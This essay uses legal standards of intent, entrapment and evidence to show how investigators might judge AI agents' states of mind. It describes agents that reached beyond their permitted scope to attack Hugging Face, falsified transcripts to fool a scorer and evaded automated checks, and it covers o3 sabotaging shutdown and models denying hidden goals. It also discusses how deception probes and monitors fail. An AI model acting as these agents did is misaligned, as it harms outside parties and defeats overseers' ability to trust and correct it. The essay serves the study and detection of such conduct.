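Many tests tempt an agent to misbehave, as undercover police sometimes tempt a suspect. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), a Nebraska farmer had ordered magazines with photographs of naked boys when they were legal. After Congress changed the law, government agents spent 26 months sending him letters and surveys from invented organizations, some of which claimed to defend free speech. When he finally ordered an illegal magazine, they arrested him. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to break the law before the government first approached him.

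Under the Model Penal Code, the entrapment defense instead depends on the methods the police use. It applies if they persuade or encourage someone in a way that creates a substantial risk that people not already ready to commit the crime will commit it.

Testers can apply the Code's question by presenting other models with the same temptation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July run from one point in its record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. The comparison is imperfect because the record came from Mythos 5's own work, and the other models might never have reached that point.

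Pressure still mattered in July, when a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions also named the networks that the agents could attack, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Yet AISI found similar behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

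In the Astra study, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had tempted it most in early testing. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it attacked in 4 of 49. Much of the behavior therefore depended on unclear limits, but some did not. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs, and always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgment. It treated the reply as permission in 44 percent of runs. An agent that honestly takes such a reply for consent can complain, somewhat as Jacobson did, that the tester encouraged it. That complaint is much weaker where Astra had noted that the message was probably automatic.

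A person may have been disposed to commit a crime before the police approached them, but a model always acts in response to some input. It is therefore useful to test how much temptation a model needs before it misbehaves. An investigator could start with an easy task and clear limits, then add a deadline, repeated failures and an open internet connection one at a time. An agent that attacks even in the easy version was ready to do so from the start. If it attacks only after dozens of failures and ambiguous permission, the test may have produced an aim that the agent would rarely have in ordinary work.

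OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. This is consistent with the institute's results, since one model can be more careful than another with someone's email but less careful in a hacking exercise.

A test also differs from the letters to Jacobson because it leaves the model unchanged when it ends. It could create a lasting disposition only if developers later trained a model on the record of the test, for example by rewarding runs in which an attack solved the exercise.

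Courts allow an entrapment defense partly because the state should not manufacture crimes and then punish people for them. A developer sets traps for a different reason, to learn what pressure makes an agent misbehave before it does so on a customer's task. The July incident involved a hard exercise, some faulty prompts and a working internet connection, but no deliberate trap.

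## Inferring a state of mind from conduct and words

Nobody can observe a purpose or a belief, so prosecutors have to prove them from what the defendant did and said. The English judge Lord Bowen said in 1885 that a man's state of mind is hard to prove but is as much a fact as the state of his digestion.

### Planning, concealment and confession

In *People v. Anderson* (1968), the California Supreme Court sorted the usual evidence of a premeditated killing into planning, motive and the manner of the killing. A man who brings a knife to a meeting may have planned to use it, a quarrel may give him a motive, and a single precise wound suggests that he had chosen his method beforehand. The court looked for very strong evidence of planning, or for a motive together with one of the other two. Any one of these facts may have an innocent explanation, since many people carry knives or have quarreled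 with someone who later died.

Concealment is evidence that a person knew he had done something wrong, but it may not show what. A man might lie about where he was on the night of a murder because he was with a lover. Since *R v Lucas* (1981), English judges have warned jurors that a lie supports guilt only if it was deliberate, concerned something that matters to the case, and came from fear of the truth about the crime. An agent that erases a log after deleting the client's folder raises the same problem, because it may have erased the log to hide the loss or only to free more space.

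Innocent people sometimes confess. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a key they had been told not to touch. Sixty-nine percent signed a confession, 28 percent came to believe it, and 9 percent invented details to go with it. American courts generally require some independent evidence before convicting someone on a confession. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" needs at least as much independent support.

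### Do people intend the natural consequences of their acts?

If a man fires a gun at someone's chest from a yard away, jurors will conclude that he meant to hurt that person, and they will nearly always be right. Judges long disagreed about whether the law could require jurors to draw that conclusion.

In *DPP v Smith* (1960), a constable told a driver with stolen goods in his car to pull over. Smith accelerated instead, with the constable clinging to the car until he fell into the path of oncoming traffic and died. Smith said he never meant to hurt him. The House of Lords restored his conviction for capital murder, judging him by what a reasonable person would have foreseen, regardless of what he foresaw himself. The High Court of Australia refused to follow the decision in 1963. Section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 then ended the rule in England. It says a court or jury is "not bound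 in law" to find that someone intended or foresaw a result merely because it was natural and probable, and must decide from all the evidence. Jurors may still draw the inference if the evidence supports it.

The US Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). According to the opinion, 18-year-old David Sandstrom admitted killing Annie Jessen but denied doing so purposely or knowingly. Two court-appointed mental health experts had described his state of mind, and his lawyer argued that he had a personality disorder made worse by alcohol. The judge told the jurors that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". They convicted him, and he received a 100-year sentence.

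The justices reversed unanimously. Montana argued that the instruction only allowed jurors to infer intent, or at most required Sandstrom to produce some evidence against it. But nobody had told the jurors they had a choice. They might have thought they had to find intent once they were sure Sandstrom had acted voluntarily, or that he had to prove he lacked it. Either reading would have relieved the prosecution of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. In a later Connecticut case, the judge had told jurors that everyone is "conclusively presumed" to intend the natural and necessary consequences of his act, which made it even clearer that they had to find intent.

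A presumption like the one in *Smith* would be even worse for AI agents. The client loses the only copy of the records in all four versions of the folder case, so the presumption would give all four agents the same grade. The ordinary inference is also weaker for an agent than for a person. Jurors can assume that a sane adult who fires a gun knows what bullets do and has that knowledge in mind, but a language model often fails to use what it knows.

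A mild presumption might be useful for a different reason, as an incentive to keep evidence. The company that runs an agent usually holds its logs, and graders could assume the higher grade whenever those logs were missing. This is roughly the burden Montana claimed to have placed on Sandstrom, but here a wrong assumption would not send anyone to prison. Engineers would have to remember, though, that a grade reached this way shows only that the logs were missing.

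### Coscia's trading programs

Prosecutors have already used a computer program to prove a trader's intent. Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under the American ban on spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the first appellate decision on the scope of the ban.

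In 2011 Coscia hired a programmer to write two trading programs. The programs placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the market, which gave other traders a false impression of supply or demand and moved the price in his favor. The programmer testified that he designed the large orders not to be filled. The programs cancelled them after a fraction of a second, or when the small order was filled, or as soon as another trader began to fill one of the large orders. The last condition is especially hard to explain innocently, because someone who wants to buy does not usually withdraw his order when he finds a seller.

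The trading record was consistent with the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. On another exchange, fewer than 1 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of those from other high-frequency traders. Coscia argued that many legitimate traders also cancel most of their orders. The court replied that legitimate conditional orders are designed to be filled if certain events occur, while his large orders were designed not to be filled.

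The design of Coscia's trading program was evidence of his intent because he had asked for it. An AI agent that learned its behavior in training may have no line of code that anyone can read as an instruction to cancel orders or destroy a client's records, so Coscia's trading record is a better model for grading the agent itself. Suppose an agent cleaning up hundreds of servers deleted 40 percent of the folders that had no backup but only 2 percent of equally large folders that had one. A wish for disk space can't explain that difference, so the pattern would be good evidence that something else influenced the agent's choices, though it would not show why the agent preferred folders without backups.

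### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest inquiry so far into the states of mind of AI agents concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

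OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that could not be completed as required. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. They began looking for a way to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. No such scorer existed, and the agents could have just submitted their flags, because OpenAI was not checking how they obtained them.

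METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were their instructions? | To use only the specified flaw, with a warning that other approaches would fail |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Agents set up the main message board on July 8, found Hugging Face passwords or keys on July 10 and attacked in force on July 11 |
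| What was their reasoning, and how did it change? | Most wanted information about the scorer, and they often recognized that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they hide what they were doing? | They tried to deceive automated systems, but rarely people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on projects that probably none could have completed alone |
| Did the exercise contribute? | Yes, since an estimated 30 to 40 percent of its targets could not be beaten in the required way |

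The agents' reasoning matters most for grading. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. The July agents differed in this from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated.

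One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and refused to take part. A second agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using access it had no right to. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. These exceptions are useful evidence because they show that agents in the same situation could see the ethical objection and that it could change what they did, though it rarely did. Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none of them told anyone.

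The agents' motives were mixed. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 21 had said they wished to help their peers. Yet Wijk and colleagues give a general inclination to help as one of the main reasons for joining. The agents' conduct is better evidence of that inclination. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but could teach the others something, and one wrote that it would never see the result. An agent that only wanted its own score would have had little reason to volunteer unless it had already given up on passing.

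The agents' concealment is also consistent with this. At least a fifth of them showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in every case the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents also often tried to get past automated security checks. The clearest attempts to mislead people were harmless-sounding descriptions on malicious submissions to Hugging Face. In the terms of the *Lucas* warning, most of the tampering shows that the agents knew the scorer would reject their method, but not that they were afraid of people finding out about the attack.

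On this evidence, the agents whose reasoning acknowledged the limits entered Hugging Face's systems purposely, to learn about the scorer, and knew they had no permission. Their motive was to pass the exercise and help one another. The evidence doesn't show that all 700 agents had the same state of mind. The investigators based their findings about awareness partly on scans of 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, and an agent that joined late on another agent's orders may have known much less than the organizers did.

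### How far to trust the investigation

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had also taken part in the attack, and a court would be very uneasy about a wiretap summary written by an associate of the suspects. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read, and in one case it failed to make clear that a submission was malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught some errors late, could not check most of the work by hand, and could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

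At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, also contained records that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skillful one would have been harder to find. The transcripts covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

OpenAI controlled access to the evidence and could redact anything that was not public. It allowed the investigators to print thirty excerpts of the original reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the report. They took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their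 conclusions.

These limits affect some findings more than others. A biased summarizer could easily distort the counts of motives. It is less likely to have invented the agents' statements that the attack was out of scope, because these appear in the agents' own words and go against the charitable bias the investigators noticed.

### Chain of thought as testimony

Courts are wary of statements made outside the courtroom because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. American evidence law makes an exception for what a person says about his own present intention, motive or plan, but usually not for what he says he remembers. "I'm going to clear that folder tonight" is better evidence of intent than an explanation given the next morning. By the same reasoning, the chain of thought a model writes before running a command deserves more weight than an apology it writes afterward.

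The July agents seem to have paid little attention to who might read their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, and one wrote that its thoughts were not necessarily logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, though they are not sure. A suspect who doesn't expect anyone to listen has less reason to lie, though he may still leave things out.

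Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favored one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. When the hint was presented as information the model had obtained without authorization, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn points by cheating. It cheated on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned the cheating less than 2 percent of the time.

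A worked example shows what such figures mean for a grader. Suppose an investigator thinks it is equally likely that a model did or did not use a hint. The model mentions a hint 25 percent of the time when it has used one and, let us say, 1 percent of the time when it hasn't. If the reasoning mentions the hint, the probability that the model used it is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 96 percent

If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the probability is

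0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 43 percent

An admission nearly settles the matter, while silence hardly changes the odds.

Models leave out what decided their answers less often in some other settings. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether it is shorter. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, has probably not shown what decided its answers. They found this in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Later that year, METR's researchers argued that the hint experiments were too easy, because a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning about it. When they made the hints so complicated that using them took several steps, the models almost always wrote the steps out.

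Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on twelve open-weight models and found that they acknowledged the hints between about 40 and 90 percent of the time. In a companion paper, he applied three methods of judging acknowledgment to the models' reasoning and got overall rates of about 70, 74 and 83 percent. A ten-point difference between two models in different studies may therefore come entirely from how the researchers judged acknowledgment.

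METR's argument is encouraging for anyone investigating a long attack, because a model can hardly plan a break-in over hundreds of steps without writing down much of the plan, even if it can use a hint without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of certain kinds of cheating, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only the model's actions. But a model can most easily leave short thoughts out of its written reasoning, such as a motive or a passing doubt, and these can determine the grade.

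A chain of thought can also mislead by being persuasive. Mythos 5's misled Anthropic's monitor in this way, and resembled the testimony of a witness who is sincere but wrong. By contrast, the models that Baker's team studied often described their cheating openly, so reading the chain of thought helped to detect it.

### Running the act again

Investigators of an AI agent, unlike courts, can often rerun the act with one fact changed, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. METR's team could not do this for most of the July agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it removed the best way to test the agents' written accounts of their reasons.

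The debate about shutdown resistance shows how much such tests can change an interpretation. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models simple math problems. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Many readers took these results as evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

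Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reexamined the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They noticed that o3 had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. Its reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete the task. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, including unfinished problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. If o3 had wanted above all to stay on, the clarification should have made little difference.

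o3 had still sabotaged the shutdown on purpose, as a means to finish the problems. The reanalysis changes the motive and what the model believed about its permission. A worker who disables an alarm because he thinks his manager wants the job finished at any cost has made a different mistake from one who disables it to avoid dismissal, and a clearer instruction would stop only the first.

Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Clearer instructions often reduced the resistance, which supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation, but some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, in one setup 97 percent of the time. Ambiguous instructions are therefore a good explanation for o3's behavior in the original experiment, but a poor one for some of the later results. Those results don't establish self-preservation, since a model may give finishing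 the task more weight than the instruction. An investigator could distinguish self-preservation from task completion by telling the model that another program will complete the remaining problems. A model that resisted only to get the problems finished should then allow the shutdown.

Investigators also need enough reruns. If an agent resists in none of 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or up to 30,000 incidents in a million tasks. A rate measures only how often the model behaves this way, so investigators still have to look at the original run to find out what the agent had noticed that time.

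### Lessons from apes

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming to efforts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which people misread intent from striking anecdotes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. Her trainers took this as a new name for the animal, but she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated what his teachers had just signed. Experimenters who study scheming may likewise have prompted the behavior without noticing, and a vivid transcript can persuade people more than a count of how often the behavior occurs.

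The Hugging Face transcripts contain many remarks that seem to express a state of mind. When one agent discovered the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which sounds like a lonely person finding company. A model trained on human writing could produce that sentence without any feeling or wish behind it. The evidence that the agents cooperated is stronger, because they sent tens of thousands of messages, divided the work and repeatedly sacrificed their own tasks.

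The investigation had no comparison group, such as the same agents given only solvable tasks, or told at the start that no scorer would read their transcripts. If agents told this had submitted the flags they had worked out and left Hugging Face alone, that would confirm that the original agents attacked to learn about the scorer. If they had attacked anyway, the original agents' stated reason would look more like an excuse.

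## Reading a state of mind from the brain or from a model's internals

Conduct, confessions and written reasoning are indirect evidence of a state of mind, and some are easy to fake. Neuroscientists have looked for more direct evidence in brain scans, and AI researchers in the numbers a language model computes as it works.

### Suitcases in a scanner

Ordinary people are bad at telling knowledge from recklessness. In 2011, the legal scholar Francis Shen and colleagues asked people to classify short crime stories, and participants confused the two grades about 45 percent of the time. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) tested whether brain scans could distinguish the two states.

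Forty volunteers decided whether to carry a suitcase through an imaginary checkpoint while a functional MRI scanner measured blood flow in their brains, a sign of which regions are active. On each trial they saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband. The instructions called it "valuable content" to avoid putting off law-abiding volunteers. Anyone who agreed to carry a suitcase got one at random. A volunteer who saw one suitcase knew it held the contraband, while a volunteer who saw five knew the risk of carrying it was 20 percent. A picture of ten tunnels, some with guards, showed the chance of a search. Half the volunteers saw the tunnels first, and the other half saw the suitcases first.

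The researchers trained a classifier on scans from the moment the suitcases appeared, using only trials in which the volunteer agreed to carry one. They then tested it on scans they had held back. The table shows how often it correctly separated trials with one suitcase from trials with more.

| Suitcases in the reckless trials | Risk of carrying contraband | Correct when volunteers already knew the search risk | Correct when they did not |
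|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50 percent | 55 percent | 32 percent |
| Three | 33 percent | 80 percent | 35 percent |
| Four | 25 percent | 76 percent | 34 percent |
| Five | 20 percent | 71 percent | 32 percent |

Researchers also score classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With five suitcases, the AUC was 0.79 for volunteers who had seen the tunnels first and 0.29 for the others. Vilares and colleagues treat 0.29 as no better than chance.

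The order should make no legal difference. A volunteer who sees a single suitcase knows what he will be carrying, whether or not he knows his chance of being searched. Vilares and colleagues suggest that the second group may have been waiting for the search risk before deciding what to do. If so, the classifier may depend on signs of deliberation as well as knowledge. The classifier also did worst at separating certainty from a 50 percent risk, the kind of close case where a jury would most want help, and its result there was not significantly better than chance.

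### Why a scan would not settle a trial

The scanner recorded the volunteers' brain activity as they made their choice. A defendant would be scanned months or years after the crime, and nobody knows whether a scan that late could recover what he had in mind at the time.

A group result also leaves much doubt about any one person. Vilares and colleagues report that their classifier stayed accurate for individual participants, but at 71 percent accuracy it is wrong about nearly three people in ten. All the volunteers came from one part of Virginia, knew the exact odds and had no fear of prison. The classifier could choose between only two answers, so it could not have recognized a courier who believed his suitcase was empty.

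The same pattern of activity can accompany several states. Activity in the anterior insula helped identify the knowing trials, but earlier studies had linked that region to risk and uncertainty in general. Activity in visual areas at the back of the brain helped identify the reckless trials, perhaps only because those trials showed more suitcases on the screen.

Recklessness also depends partly on whether the risk was justified. A nurse who takes a 20 percent risk of carrying contraband to reach a dying patient may have the same odds in mind as a courier who takes it for $50, but only the courier's risk is clearly unjustified. A brain scan can't measure justification or show whether a knowing courier deserves more punishment than a reckless one. Vilares and colleagues warn against changing legal practice because of one study and call for more studies from independent laboratories. They think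 their result matters mainly as evidence that the Model Penal Code's distinction between knowledge and recklessness corresponds to a real psychological difference.

Courts have considered brain tests as evidence of intent and memory. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist charged with health care fraud offered brain scans to show that he had not meant to cheat. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision to exclude them. The scans took place years after the disputed bills, and the expert admitted that he could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully. In 2008, a court in Pune, India, convicted a woman of murder partly because a test of her brain's electrical activity supposedly showed that she remembered the crime. Two years later, India's Supreme Court ruled that investigators may not give people such tests without their consent.

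### How a probe works

The nearest thing to a brain scan of a language model is a record of its activations, the numbers it computes at each of its layers as it processes each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, the commonest kind of probe calculates

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

A probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. To train a probe for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive texts, run them through the model and adjust the probe's weights until the deceptive texts score higher. They then choose a threshold that few honest texts exceed, and test the probe on material unlike the training texts.

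Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the best-known deception probes in 2025. They had a model process the same factual statements after being told to be honest and after being told to be dishonest, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. They reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive answers.

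An instruction to be dishonest changes more than whether the model lies, so a probe may learn to detect something else that changed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples designed to separate truth from features that usually accompany it. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. On the main model tested, seven of the eight probes ranked the false answers as more truthful than the true ones. These probes seem to have learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The eighth passed this test but failed others. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions required a false answer, passed all three of the paper's tests. Its training data was designed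 to prevent the confusions those tests check for, so it may still fail on others.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that some probes detected a deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive anyone. Such a probe might be useful as a warning, but a grader who relied on it could conclude that a model had lied when it had only been told to.

### Lies that the text does not reveal

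In most early tests, the model had just been told to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model assumed its user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating her sentences into French, but said it had no information about her gender. On models like this, the typical balanced accuracy of a probe modeled on Goldowsky-Dill's fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.) The score of a probe trained on the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

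In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on the same kind of problem. They trained larger probes, some of which read many layers and tokens at once, on about 153,000 labeled transcripts. In one test, two models both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. They removed the chains of thought so the text no longer revealed which model had the goal. Their probe caught 94 percent of the false denials and flagged 3 percent of the honest ones.

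A simpler method did about as well as the probe on the full set of eight models with hidden goals. The method was to ask each model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Its median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. On these models, much of what the probe found could therefore also be found by questioning the model and looking at the probabilities behind its answer.

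Another of their models had learned to steer business customers toward renting computers from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so, but it behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 percent of its denials to business customers and only 2 percent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is in its role with free users. A grader would therefore have to take the reading in the situation where the misconduct happened, since a model questioned later in a different role might honestly deny it.

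### Labels without ground truth

Vilares's team knew which volunteers were in the knowing state because anyone shown a single suitcase understands the situation. Researchers have no equally reliable way to label a language model's states. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can confidently label too few examples as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something.

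Some of a model's apparent lies may be reflexes. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be aiming to affect what Alice believes. Other apparent lies may be fiction. In one common test, a model plays a guard who has to tell the president whether a secure site is safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, as if it were writing a story. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise, so it may not have been lying when it called itself Qwen.

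Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says so once it is no longer under pressure to say otherwise, or if it had to learn it to do well in training. Most of their training data depends on the first test. This may work well for detecting lies, but it would be a poor way to label knowledge for grading. An agent that overlooked the file named "ONLY COPY" would count as believing the folder was the only copy, although its fault was closer to negligence. A probe trained on such labels could learn to treat available information as knowledge.

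A probe trained on examples labelled using the chain of thought may work only when the model writes about its deception. Cooney and colleagues also point to a circularity. Researchers must detect what a test model believes to prove that it is lying, so they can test their detectors only on lies that somebody can already expose. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may help when used with other tools.

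### Unspoken words

A probe tests for one thing that researchers have chosen in advance. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists words that a model is ready to use, even if the model never writes them.

The researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. The score for every word in the model's vocabulary is then

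scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here *h* is the activations under study, *W* is the model's table for converting its final layer into words, and norm and softmax are rescaling steps. Averaging picks out the words the model is generally disposed to output, not just those it is about to output. For example, when Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the highest-ranked words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

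In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognized the test, and removing those patterns could bring out hidden malicious behavior. In a case like that of Mythos 5, which wrote at length that the internet around it was simulated, an investigator could check whether words like "fake" ranked just as high when its commands returned evidence of a real system.

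The researchers call the lens imperfect, and its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A list of words also leaves out much of a state of mind. "Secretly" doesn't show who is hiding what from whom, and the lens might find "trick" in an agent that suspects someone is tricking it. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 was aware that its actions were "transgressive" is equally limited evidence for a grade.

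### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe will mostly raise false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive episodes and flags 1 percent of honest ones, and that one episode in a thousand is deceptive. The probability that an alarm is right is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9 percent

The table shows how this changes with the frequency of deception.

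| Deceptive episodes | True alarms per million episodes | False alarms per million episodes | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91 percent |

A company that monitors all of an agent's ordinary work is probably near the top of the table, where an alarm may justify a closer look but not a finding of misconduct. An investigator who already has good reason to suspect a run is nearer the bottom, where the same alarm is much stronger evidence. But the alarm adds little if the probe is reacting to the same thing that made the investigator suspicious, such as a strange sentence in the log.

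If one episode in a thousand is deceptive and the probe catches 95 percent of those, it can flag only about one honest episode in 9,500 for nine in ten of its alarms to be right. Recent results are well short of that. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements with an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is a perfect score. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9 percent of the runs that contained such statements, and at 2 percent it caught 56.8 percent.

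False alarms also add up over a long task. If a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of steps and its errors are independent, an honest run of 200 steps has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure would probably be lower. But a grader needs to know whether a published error rate refers to steps or to whole runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their best probes outperformed monitors that read only the agent's actions, but they also say false alarms may be a problem in real use.

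### What is easier with a model

The delay that makes brain scans so unhelpful in court need not affect readings from a model. A developer can save the activations while the agent works, or recompute them afterwards, but only by running the saved text through the same model. The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what Gemini had done. It can show that a record registers as deceptive in GLM, but it doesn't read Gemini's own state. Outside investigators would also be unable to take such readings now from the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI decided to deactivate it.

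Individual cases are also easier with models than with people, because researchers can train a probe on thousands of runs of the model they are grading, while a classifier for a defendant's brain has to learn mostly from other people's brains. Cooney and colleagues trained their detectors separately for each model and still saw the large drop on hidden beliefs, so training on the same model doesn't solve the problem of bad examples.

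A pattern in a model's internals is no easier to interpret than one in the brain. The anterior insula responds to more than guilty knowledge, and several probes built to detect deception responded to obedience. But AI researchers can test rival explanations much faster, because they can write thousands of examples in which obeying an instruction means saying something false.

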